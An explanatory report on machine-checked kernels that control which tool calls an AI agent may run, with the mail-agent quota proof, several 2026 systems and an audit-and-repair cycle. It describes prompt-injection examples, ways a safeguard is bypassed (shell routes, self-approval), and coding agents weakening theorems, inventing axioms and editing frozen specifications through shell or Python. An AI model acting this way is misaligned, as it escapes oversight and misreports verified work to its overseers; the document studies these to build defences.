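# Building verified kernels through repeated audits, and what their proofs establish about a deployed AI agent

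## What a verified kernel is and where it sits in an AI agent

A verified kernel is a small software component with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the component must do or must never do. "Machine-checked" means that a program called a proof checker has accepted every step of the proof. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. Developers have begun to put verified kernels inside agents, usually where the software decides whether to allow an action the model has requested.

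For decades, proving software correct took so much work that it was confined to a few critical systems. Coding agents, which write programs and proofs on request, have reduced that work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many coding agents working in parallel on a proof about xv6, a small operating system. The proof development is 1.6 million lines long, but people don't need to read most of it as long as the proof checker accepts it and it establishes the intended theorem. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that verification can save reviewers' time, using the illustrative example of an engineer who reads a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of generated code. The saving is real only if those 25 lines specify the right behavior and the verified component is placed where it can control what the agent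 does.

### One turn of an agent

The running example is a mail agent that helps a team with a software project and can read the project's files and send messages. In ordinary words, the team wants to limit the agent to three messages per task to people outside the team, and to have a person approve each message before it goes out.

Suppose a user asks this agent to tell an outside supplier which bugs are still open. The turn in which the message goes out runs as follows.

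1. The model receives the request and the history so far, and produces text.
2. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, parses that text. If it finds a tool call, it extracts the name of the operation and its arguments: "send message", an address and a body.
3. The harness runs the tool, which contacts a mail server.
4. The server delivers the message. This is the effect, a change outside the agent's own computation.
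5. The harness writes the result ("sent", or an error) into the history, and the next turn begins.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same cycle. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state, and it repeats these steps until it reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines tool calling as the model generating a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters.

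The model only produces text, and the harness sends the mail in step 3. A check between steps 2 and 3 can therefore stop a message whatever led the model to produce the request. Such a check is useful because the model reads material from strangers. In one of Dehghantanha's scenarios, a coding assistant downloads a popular project whose README file contains an instruction for any AI to fetch and execute a program, and the assistant may follow it. A file in the mail agent's project could likewise contain a request to forward the whole folder to an unknown address. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted generator of code and validating its output before anything executes.

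Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a kernel for this position. Their Python harness forwards each proposed call to a core written in Lean, a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems. The core compares the call with its record of the task so far. Python invokes the tool only after the call has passed and the core has counted it against the sending quota and used up any approval it needs. The core also processes each result at step 5, before the agent can use it, because later decisions may depend on that result. For example, an address returned by a directory lookup may become the only one to which the agent can send.

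Other designs place the component differently. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the decision to a gateway outside the agent's own machine, where the agent can neither read nor modify the policy. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, combines the decision with a tamper-evident log, so that other people can later verify what the agent did. (Neither author offers a machine-checked proof of the component.)

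A kernel works on formal data such as numbers, identifiers and records. Other code, called the boundary adapter, must turn the harness's request into that form and turn the kernel's "allow" into a real message. The kernel's proof does not cover the adapter.

### Several things called a kernel

The word "kernel" has three meanings in this literature, and all three may appear on one page. In an operating system, the kernel is the software that runs in the hardware's privileged mode, where any fault can damage everything else. *seL4* describes a kernel of this kind, with about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof of correctness. In a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs, the kernel is the small trusted core that accepts or rejects them; "proof checker" is a clearer name. In an agent, the kernel is a small component that decides which tool calls may run. GPU kernels, the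 routines that do arithmetic on graphics processors, are different from all three.

Shivakumar and colleagues' system involves all three. Its Lean core decides on tool calls, and Lean's proof checker accepted the theorems about that core. The whole program runs on an operating-system kernel, which those theorems don't cover.

Zhang describes PunkGo, the component behind the tamper-evident log, as a verified kernel, but it does not yet meet the definition used here because no proof checker has examined a proof about it. The design may still be sound. The paper supports its five central properties with proof sketches and tests against simulated attacks, and it lists machine-checked verification as future work.

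### What a proof establishes, and what it rests on

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. *seL4* illustrates the difference with a one-line program on two whole numbers: if x is less than y, compute x/y, and otherwise compute y/x. Two tests can run every line and take every branch without an error, but the program still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1. An attempt to prove that the program never divides by zero would fail on that case.

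Specifications contain two kinds of property. A safety property rules out something bad, and any violation happens at an identifiable moment. "The agent never sends a fourth external message" is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every approved message eventually leaves". The distinction matters because a kernel that rejects everything satisfies the safety property without delivering any approved message. Shivakumar and colleagues note that in their own example, where the agent should deliver a report once, rejecting every send would also fail the task. They therefore search separately for forbidden sends and for useful deliveries. On a banking benchmark, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed tool calls that the agents produced, but also one legitimate first-time payment.

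Liveness is also harder for a kernel to ensure on its own. The kernel can withhold permission by itself, but it cannot make a broken mail server work or a busy reviewer answer.

Every proof about running software depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Shivakumar and colleagues list the following in the trusted computing base for their Lean core: the Python code that translates policies, the transport of data between Python and Lean, the code that dispatches tools, and the Lean compiler and runtime. They also assume that the tools perform only the effects that the application has declared.

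Researchers disagree about whether the language model belongs on such a list. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt in the agent's trusted computing base, but also tells developers not to trust the model's output. Shivakumar and colleagues leave the model out and assume that it may deliberately propose forbidden calls. The two positions suit different goals. The agent can't do its job well unless the model works, but a kernel in the right place stops a fourth message from leaving whatever the model does, which is the main reason to put one there.

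### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The definition of the right place dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. The threat was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent that has read a stranger's instructions is in a similar position, since it is already inside the system and has real permissions.

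Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's proposal for this problem. A reference monitor would compare every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

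He called the software part of this machinery the "security kernel", and the small decision component in an agent descends from it. He also showed that Honeywell's GCOS III failed the requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism, because most of the operating system ran with memory checks suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

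The requirement that a kernel be small explains the interest in proof. Anderson doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. Such a team may find some flaws, but if it finds none, he wrote, the owners know only that the system's security is unknown. A proof can give a firmer answer for a component of a few hundred or a few thousand lines.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant invocation its current name, complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal running, and they warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The mail agent's approval step is what their glossary calls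 a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that there is a chance for human judgment.

An agent has complete mediation when every effect in scope passes through the component that authorises it. If the team later gives the mail agent a tool for running shell commands, the agent can send mail from the command line without going through the kernel. A dozen messages could go out while the kernel's count stays at zero, and the theorem about the kernel would still be true. Kodathala reports that attacks on all 15 tested models fell to a 0% success rate with the gateway in place, but limits the claim to calls that the harness routes through the gateway.

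Anderson listed what the reference monitor leaves out, including user identification, physical security and the protection of communications. The first omission also applies to the mail agent. A kernel can require an approval record before it releases a message, but it cannot check whether the project leader created that record or whether she read the message before approving it.

### Audit-driven development

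In this report, "audit-driven development" means that a team uses repeated audits of statements, assumptions and integration to decide what to repair next and what it may claim. The literature has no settled definition of the term. An audit is a structured attempt to find a difference between a claim and the evidence for it. The proof checker must still accept the proof, but the team's work continues after that.

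Spec-driven development is a related, better-established practice in which a coding agent works from specifications, plans and task lists instead of from a chat. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a version in which the user approves each stage and a second agent reviews each document against a list of known defects. They report that almost every control in it is an instruction that the same model carries out. Such a workflow can produce good software without proving any theorems. Audit-driven development, as the term is used here, starts with an existing theorem and examines how much it establishes.

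Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, points out that a Lean proof can compile and still prove something other than the intended statement, or rely on unacceptable assumptions. Lwin's framework therefore compares the proved statement with the intended one and inspects the axioms behind it. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software, reports that an audit of its specifications found two contradictory requirements for one small text-decoding function, so no program could have met both. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and proved. Standard test data, trials with other implementations and human review of the specifications caught defects that the proofs had missed.

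### A correct component and a safe agent

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the mail agent, φ might include "every external message passes through the kernel" and "approval records come from a real reviewer", and ψ would be the limit of three approved messages. A verified agent can still disappoint its owners if φ is false in the real world, as it is once the agent has a shell, or if ψ holds but the result is one that nobody wanted.

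Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call these the model gap and the requirement gap, and give an example of both. A coding agent was asked to speed up a program that stores and returns values. It noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so it made the program regenerate them on demand instead of storing them. The new version achieved six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but the written requirements had not said that the program must store the values it is given. A formal proof would not have helped, since it would have shown only that the program met the stated requirements under the stated conditions. A sound proof closes a third gap, between the program and its written requirements. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, and leaves the other two gaps to human approval of the specification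 and to evidence from the running system.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either of those gaps is closed. A kernel's narrow job makes the difficulty more manageable, because a limit of three approved messages is far easier to state than "store data properly". But the theorem also leaves out most of what the team cares about. Even if the mail agent's kernel is correct, the harness has no other route to the mail server, and a real person approves every message, the agent can still give the supplier the wrong list of bugs or include a paragraph from a confidential plan that the reviewer overlooks. The kernel would still meet its specification in both cases. A claim that the agent is safe covers everything it does and the people it affects, and the kernel's proof supplies only part of the evidence for that claim.

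## Choosing what to prove and connecting the proof to running code

The mail agent's limit of three approved external messages is still an informal requirement, but a proof checker requires a formal statement. Before writing a proof, the team has to decide which effects the theorem covers, which property it states about them, what it assumes about the language model, and which program it describes.

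### From a wish to a formal statement

The effects must be defined first, because "a message to someone outside the team" is ambiguous. A message can have two outside recipients, or go to a mailing list with outside members. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) addresses the same problem for an agent that tests a client's websites for security holes. The client's letter permits tests on all subdomains of its domain, but doesn't specify whether that includes a subdomain that points to another company's servers, or whether the agent may follow a redirect to a different domain. In the formal version, software turns the domain pattern into a set of network addresses and ports, and a request to any other target is out of scope.

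This decision also limits where a kernel can be placed. The same letter allows only GET and HEAD, two types of web request that normally just read information. A check in the operating system can't read the request type inside an encrypted connection, so a kernel that enforces this rule has to check the request while it is still readable.

Suppose the mail agent's team counts one message to one outside address as one external message. A message with two outside recipients then counts as two, as it does in Agenra, the system that Shivakumar and colleagues built. The team must also decide whether a failed attempt counts. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, limits how many chat messages users can send and gives the quota back when a message fails. Agenra gives nothing back, which is safer for a strict limit because a mail server can deliver a message and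 lose the connection before confirming it. Giving the quota back in that case would allow a fourth delivery.

The property has to concern what the kernel can observe. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) restrict their theorems to "boundary-enforceable" properties, those expressible in terms of the requested action, its arguments, the resulting effect and the recorded state. These include a limit on messages but not a requirement that messages be truthful, which depends on what the text means. David and colleagues also exclude secrets hidden in the body of a permitted message or in the delays between messages.

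The property should also describe what leaves the system. A kernel that recorded three messages but sent five would still satisfy a theorem that covered only its records. Moon and Varshney avoid this problem by stating their policy in terms of the events the software emits and deriving the facts about its records from that policy.

The team doesn't need to assume anything about the model, and the proof shows why.

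### The mail kernel and its proof

The kernel's state has two parts. The remaining quota, q, starts at 3. For each possible message m, meaning an exact text to an exact address, A(m) is the number of unused approvals and starts at 0.

The kernel accepts two kinds of input, approve(m) from the reviewer's screen and request(m) from the agent. The transition rule gives the kernel's response to each.

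| Input | Condition | Output | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(m) | none | none | A(m) goes up by 1 |
| request(m) | q > 0 and A(m) > 0 | send(m) | q and A(m) each go down by 1 |
| request(m) | any other case | reject | none |

A trace is a finite list of inputs together with the kernel's outputs. At any point in a trace, let S be the total number of sends so far, S(m) the number of sends of message m, and P(m) the number of approvals of m. The trace property is that at every point, S ≤ 3 and S(m) ≤ P(m) for every m. The nth send of m must therefore come after at least n approvals of m.

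The natural method is induction: show that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. But knowing that S ≤ 3 before a send does not show that S ≤ 3 afterwards. The proof needs a stronger statement that includes the state, called an invariant:

S + q = 3, and S(m) + A(m) = P(m) for every message m.

At the start, q is 3 and every other number is 0, so both equations hold. Suppose they hold after some sequence of inputs, and consider the next input.

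- If it is approve(m), then A(m) and P(m) both go up by 1. Nothing else changes, so both equations still hold.
- If it is a request that the kernel allows, then S goes up by 1 and q goes down by 1. S(m) goes up by 1 and A(m) goes down by 1. Both sums stay the same.
- If it is a request that the kernel rejects, nothing changes.

The equations therefore hold after every finite sequence of inputs. Since q and A(m) can't be negative, S ≤ 3 and S(m) ≤ P(m). The second equation also shows that the number of approvals used up, P(m) − A(m), equals the number of sends of m.

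The middle case depends on the conditions in the rule. If a programmer deletes "q > 0", the kernel can send when q is 0. Natural numbers in Lean stop at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and S + q would be 4 after a fourth send. The proof would fail at that step.

A kernel that rejects every request would satisfy the same trace property, so the team should also prove that the kernel leaves a sequence unchanged if it already obeys the rule. David and colleagues use the established term "transparency" for this property. Suppose the agent makes at most three requests, and each has its own earlier approval. Before each request, the kernel has sent fewer than three messages, so q > 0, and an approval for that message remains, so A(m) > 0. The kernel therefore allows all the requests.

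Both proofs assume that the kernel finishes with one input before it starts the next. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each has access only to its own records. If both spend at once, the total is $105,000. In Sterling's design, the agents can only propose, and a single component with access to the whole state decides. The mail kernel would have the same problem if two requests both read q = 1 before either reduced it. Agenra's theorems also assume one call at a time, and a lock in its code keeps calls from overlapping.

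### Why the property doesn't depend on the model

The induction step covers every possible next input, so the proof covers every finite sequence of requests, regardless of their source. This includes any sequence the model produces, whatever the model is like and whatever instructions it has read in a stranger's file.

Moon and Varshney make this precise by representing the AI as any function from the history so far to the next action. To handle a model that behaves randomly, they fix the random choices and apply the same argument. They wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the model using what verification researchers call "havoc". The method that stands for the model has no body, so the verifier can use only the method's return type and has to consider every action of that type.

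The team could instead assume something about the model, for example that it usually ignores instructions in files. They would need evidence for that assumption, and new evidence for each new model. The kernel's theorem stays the same when a more capable model replaces the old one.

David and colleagues argue against approving tools in advance, because no program can decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose language, whether that tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Such a program could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. A kernel avoids the question by checking each effect when the agent requests it.

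Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions means we don't have to trust it for this property, but we still have to trust other parts of the system. For example, the parser that turns the model's text into request(m) might drop a second recipient that the mail tool later restores. The kernel would then have checked a different message from the one that is sent.

The guarantee also depends on the list of possible actions. Moon and Varshney warn that including a general shell command in the interface reduces the guarantee to whatever one can say about the shell.

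Approvals need the most care. The proof treats approve(m) as arbitrary too, so the theorem would remain true but be useless if the agent could approve its own messages. Agenra's interface lets the agent propose calls but not issue approvals. This protection relies on object identity within one Python process, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confine arbitrary Python code.

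### Three routes from the proof to running code

So far the theorem is about a table with three rows, but the mail agent runs a program. A refinement proof can connect the two. Suppose the program keeps a log of sent messages and a list of approval records, and marks each record when it uses it. The program doesn't store q. The proof relates the program's state to the kernel's by defining q as 3 minus the length of the log and A(m) as the number of unmarked records for m.

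The team has to show that the program and the table start in matching states, and that every step of the program corresponds to a step in the table that has the same output and leaves the two states matching. By induction, the program can only produce outputs that the table permits, so the limit of three also applies to the program.

Even then, "the program" may mean source code in a prover's language, a translation of code written outside the prover, or a separate model. Each leads to a different way of connecting the proof to the running code.

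**Running the proved program.** A team can compile the same Lean functions that its theorems describe, or generate Python from verified Dafny source. This route leaves the compiler, runtime and boundary adapter unproved. It can also be slower, although the slowdown in Agenra is small. For workflows of three to five calls, median times were 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds with a Python version.

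The larger drawback is that someone has to write the component in the prover's language. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a talk by a leader of verification teams at Amazon Web Services, describes an AI conversion of the compression library zlib from C to Lean. It took about a week and came with 32,000 lines of proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem covers the Lean version, so programs that still use the C library don't get the guarantee. In Leo de Moura's separate presentation of the theorem, it also applies only to inputs smaller than 1 GiB, a condition missing from the plain-language requirement.

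One route is to **translate existing code into a prover's language**. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach report using it for cryptographic code in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026). The tools Aeneas and Hax translate code in the programming language Rust into Lean functions. With Aeneas, each translated function returns a value, fails, or never finishes. If the mail kernel stored q as an unsigned number in Rust, q − 1 would become an operation that fails when q is zero, so the proof would have to show that the program rules out zero before subtracting.

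This route adds the translator to the trusted computing base. Lean's proof checker checks only the Lean code, not whether it matches the Rust, although Klaus and colleagues call the checker the trust boundary of their pipeline. They cite an independent analysis that found their translator, Hax, produces such mismatches for certain Rust patterns, and they limited their work to simple functions that they consider Hax to translate reliably.

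The tools also handle only part of the language. Aeneas could not translate fold_matrix, a function from the cryptographic toolkit Plonky3, because the function works with many number types. The team therefore wrote fold_step, a simpler version for 64-bit numbers. They proved that, for inputs within stated bounds, none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows and the result agrees with an independent mathematical definition. They say that fold_step is equivalent to the production function, but they don't prove it. A team that verifies a substitute like this has moved to the third route and needs the tests that go with it.

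The project's running example is only partly proved. A summary of the project lists six theorems about one scheduling function under the heading of what was proved, but according to the text, an AI prover completed only two. The other four still contain Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Verus, another tool that Pant describes, avoids the translation into Lean. Programmers write conditions beside the Rust code, and an automatic solver checks them. Verus removes these conditions from the running program, so if a proof assumes that the caller supplies a valid address, and the caller is an unproved Python harness, the team has to add its own runtime check.

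**A team can prove properties of a model and test the production code against it.** Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for authorization policies, works this way. Its developers wrote the specification in Lean and the production version in Rust. One of Cedar's rules is that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. According to Pant, they run both versions on about 100 million randomly generated inputs every night and don't ship a release until the versions meet the agreement requirement.

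The theorems are about the Lean model, and these tests don't prove that the Rust code agrees with it on every input. The chance of finding a disagreement depends on how often the generator produces an input that reveals it. Suppose one generated input in a billion reveals it, and the tests are independent. One night of 100 million tests then has about a 10% chance of finding the disagreement, and 30 nights have about a 95% chance. If the generator never produces such an input, running more tests won't find the disagreement.

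The mail kernel would have to be tested with sequences of requests and approvals. A faulty version that ignored the quota would agree with the model until the fourth approved request, so a test generator that rarely matched requests with approvals would probably miss the fault. Shivakumar and colleagues describe Cedar as a system for authorizing and analyzing requests, whereas the mail limit depends on how much of the quota earlier requests have used. A team that used Cedar for this rule would have to keep the count elsewhere and supply it with each request.

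This route suits a company that already has fast production code and wants to keep it. A new kernel for one agent is small and has no older version to preserve, so running the proved program is usually better.

### Three designs for agents

Three recent papers apply these methods to agents, and each reports its authors' own results. Moon and Varshney's paper appeared in a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The papers on Agenra and alignment contracts are preprints.

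#### Containment Verification

Moon and Varshney verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The loop accepts four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps.

Dafny checks that an abstract description of the loop obeys the policy for every sequence of actions the model could choose. It also checks that a more detailed state machine refines that description. Together, these checks prove that every event the state machine emits satisfies the policy. Dafny then compiles the verified loop to Python.

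The guarantee for the deployed agent depends on every effect passing through this loop, a property the paper calls effect exclusivity. It also relies on the correctness of the policy, the definitions that relate the two descriptions, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that turns model output into one of the four action types. The paper states that the theorem is about the state machine, not the running Python.

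In a test on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled Python program recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the program, but a test of recorded events would not detect an effect that bypassed the record.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs in four runs on two example agents. One result shows why the choice of property matters even when a proof succeeds. The second agent retrieved documents from an approved list, but the template for the specification had fields only for file reads and tool calls. One version of the generated specification left the list of tool calls empty, so the statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true in every state and placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the pipeline's automatic quality checks.

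#### Agenra

Agenra comes closest to the mail kernel. It keeps separate quotas for what the user permits and what the application permits, and a call must fit within both. An approval covers one exact call, and is stricter than the mail kernel's because it refers to stored values as well as their text. If the agent writes a summary again, it needs a new approval even if the words are identical.

Under the approval theorem, every protected call that reaches a tool has passed the other checks and consumed an unused approval that matches it exactly. No approval can release two calls, even if the first one fails. The theorem applies to calls that leave Agenra, so a mail server could still deliver one message twice.

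Shivakumar and colleagues list what each guarantee still depends on. Some of their proofs are about functions that run in the deployed core, while others apply only if the surrounding application behaves as described.

| Guarantee | What the Lean proofs cover | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Calls stay within quotas and use up their approvals | Selected functions in the deployed core | Every call passes through Agenra, one at a time, and only trusted code issues approvals |
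| An argument comes from the required tool | The check in the deployed core | The application reports all the inputs a tool used, and the tool does its job |
| Public messages contain nothing derived from private data, except through an approved release | The deployed core, for supported operations | Data labels are right, and release tools remove the secrets |
| A search finds no forbidden workflow up to a fixed length | The search over a supplied model | The model includes every possible tool result and reviewer action |

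All four rows also rely on the Python translation and on the tools themselves, and none covers the complete system.

The proofs about revised permissions show that existing workflows still work, which a team might easily confuse with safety. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the system tries the permission for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses it up, so a later request to delete B fails, although the change was meant to allow more. The agent can also delete A twice. The researchers tested the checks on 51 revisions they had written themselves, and the checks certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. But a revision that preserves workflows can still break a limit. For example, raising the mail agent's quota from three messages to four would preserve every old workflow and allow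 a fourth message.

The tests with live models give limited support for the value of the proof. In one set of trials, attackers tried to make an agent send a private report. Without a guard, a Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 attempts and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simpler handwritten guard. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In separate GitHub tasks, no attack on a Claude model succeeded even without a guard, so those trials showed no security benefit. One of the Claude models, Haiku, got far enough in its tasks to encounter only 12 of the 18 attacks.

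The trials also showed that Agenra's original policy was missing a rule, even though the proofs about the core were correct. The policy required the body of a message to be public, but did not require it to come from the tool that prepares the public report. When the researchers replayed calls from the trials, the policy allowed five whose body came from another source, while the handwritten guard allowed none. A new rule blocked all five.

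#### Alignment Contracts

David and colleagues prove a more general theorem about a simpler object. A contract lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden effects, the budgets, and where the agent may send declared information. Their monitor allows an effect only if it meets every clause of the contract, given the effects already allowed. For a budget B, the new effect and all earlier ones together must use no more than B. If each external message uses 1 unit and B is 3, this condition is equivalent to the mail kernel's q > 0.

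The theorem is that, for any finite sequence of proposed effects, the ones the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. The proof is an induction like the one above, and Lean has checked it. But the contract stays fixed during a task, so handling the mail agent's one-use approvals, which arrive mid-task, would require an extension.

The paper presents no implementation of the monitor and no tests of a deployed agent. It leaves three obligations to anyone who builds the monitor. First, every real effect must correspond to an accurate formal event. Second, that event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must prevent the effect. Third, the software must report every flow of information that the contract is supposed to control.

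The Lean development contains a theorem about a "concrete deployment" that changes over time. In that theorem, a deployment consists of a set of proposed traces and a true-or-false flag for whether the monitor is in place, and "safe" means the flag is true. A team with a real mail server would still have to establish that its monitor is in place.

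## Organising development as a cycle of audits and repairs

A coding agent can write the mail kernel, its theorems and their proofs in a single session. If the proof checker rejects a proof, the agent can repair the code or change the theorem until it can be proved, and the checker accepts either result.

Suppose the agent left out the condition q > 0, so the proof that S ≤ 3 fails. The agent could restore the condition, or it could add a premise that the trace contains at most three requests. The theorem with that premise is true, but it holds for any kernel that sends at most one message per request, including one with no quota.

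Agents do take such shortcuts. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) supervised an agent that wrote a compiler and its proofs in Lean. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and explained why that was acceptable. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), agents invented eleven axioms, which are statements that the verifier accepts without proof. A later run, which cost $45, proved the properties that all eleven were meant to express.

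These agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had agents build verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, and could not tell from the data which false successes were honest mistakes and which were attempts to game a check. In both cases, the remedy is for someone other than the theorem's author to compare the theorem with the requirement.

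### The steps of the cycle

The procedure below combines practices from several projects. Its core is an audit loop that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *CompCert4Lean* to move a verified C compiler from one proof assistant to another.

1. Freeze a snapshot, so that all reviewers examine the same version of the code, statements, proofs and tool settings.
2. List every claim and definition. For the mail kernel, the list includes the state, the transition rule, the meanings of S, S(m) and P(m), each theorem, each axiom or unfinished proof, and the ordinary-language requirement behind each theorem.
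3. Give each item to a reviewer who did not write it.
4. Classify each finding by severity, using levels that the team has defined in advance.
5. Repair the defect, and have someone review the repair.
6. Add a regression check that would detect the same defect if it came back.
7. Take a new snapshot and repeat. Review again everything that depends on a changed definition, even if nobody edited it.
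8. Stop according to a rule that the team chose before the first round.

An instruction alone is not enough to freeze a specification. Philipp's system blocked the implementing agents from changing frozen specifications with their file-editing tools. When Philipp tested this protection, ordinary shell commands still changed the files. The repaired version blocks the common commands, but an agent could still write to the files through a Python program. An agent that finds a specification unworkable is allowed to report the conflict with evidence, but not to edit the specification.

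Philipp also attaches a "trust manifest" to each component. It lists every place where the code bypasses the verifier and the reason for each, and a tool reports any difference between the list and the code. A team can then permit a justified exception without letting an agent add another unnoticed.

Reviewers need to work independently of the author's account. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents rewrite ten Linux utilities from their manuals, with tests but no proofs. Their auditing agents started in a clean context, without the authoring agent's conversation. This separation helped, but a single audit round was still unreliable. In *less*, a program for paging through text, eleven command-line options had no effect because the program stored but never used them. Four audit rounds missed these defects, as did a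 test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

The mail team could rate findings at three levels of severity. A finding is critical if a claim is false, empty or weaker than the requirement, and major if evidence is missing or other code can't use a theorem as intended. Minor findings concern names, comments and style.

Repairs need review because findings and repairs can both be wrong. An auditor of *grep*, a text-search program, reported that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as "unlimited". An agent made the change, and the next auditor reread the manual and had the change reversed. In *Vero*, one audit found four specifications that lacked a necessary condition on their inputs. A second auditor rejected the first draft of the repair, and the team adopted a single condition for all four.

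A regression check is useful only if it can fail. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes checks that pass when what they should examine is missing. The project found 47 such checks in its published catalogue and 14 more in its own tests. A reviewer can easily overlook this defect because each assertion is true. The team should therefore run every new check on the old snapshot first and confirm that it fails there.

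Repeated rounds also find copies of known defects. In *less*, one round fixed a failure to close a file, the next found three more cases of the same fault, and a later round found another. A reviewer who finds a defect should immediately search the rest of the code for the same pattern.

Stopping rules usually combine a quality condition with a limit on effort. Shafique and colleagues repeated their security audits until no high- or medium-severity findings remained or they had done 20 audits. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its cycles typically settled in two or three rounds, and that its automated review of code changes stops when no comments remain or after five iterations. The team should record which condition ended the process, because findings may remain if it stopped at the limit.

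Even passing every test and audit is weak evidence that software is complete. The agents' version of *make*, which builds software from instructions in a file, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audit rounds, but could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Repairing it took about another week.

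### One finding in the mail kernel

Suppose the agent's early mail kernel kept a single count, A, of unused approvals for all messages. It allowed a request when q > 0 and A > 0. The theorem was S ≤ 3 and S ≤ P, where P was the total number of approvals. The code and the theorem contained the same mistake, so the proof succeeded, using the invariant S + q = 3 and S + A = P. The record of the finding could look like this.

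| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and snapshot | Finding 7, snapshot 3 |
| Requirement | A person approves each external message before it goes out |
| Items affected | The rule for request(m) and the theorem S ≤ P |
| Reviewer | An agent that had the requirement and the formal statements, but not the author's notes or proof |
| Counterexample | approve(m₁), then request(m₂). The kernel sends m₂, which nobody approved, while S = P = 1 |
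| Severity | Critical, because the kernel breaks the requirement |
| Human decision | The project leader confirms that an approval covers one exact text to one exact address |
| Repair | The kernel keeps a separate count A(m) for each message, and the theorem becomes S(m) ≤ P(m) for every m |
| Regression check | The two inputs above must end in a rejection. The check fails on snapshot 3 and passes on snapshot 4 |
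| Evidence to renew | All proofs about the kernel, and the review of the boundary adapter, which must now pass on the identity of the approved message |
| Closure | A second reviewer repeats the checks on snapshot 4, finds no other place that pools approvals, and closes the finding |

The transparency theorem would not have exposed this mistake. It covers only runs in which every request has its own earlier approval and fits the quota, and the faulty kernel allows every request in such a run. The counterexample is the most valuable entry in the record because anyone can rerun it without trusting the reviewer.

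### CompCert4Lean

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Wang and colleagues ported its verified core from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean, in about six weeks, with one expert directing many coding agents. The part they ported contains 149,038 lines of Rocq.

They divided the work into 166 units and had the agents translate the definitions and theorem statements first. Most proofs had to wait until reviewers had compared the translation with the Rocq source. Otherwise, a mistake in a shared definition would have spread into many agents' proofs, and Lean would have accepted those proofs because it has no access to the original Rocq statements.

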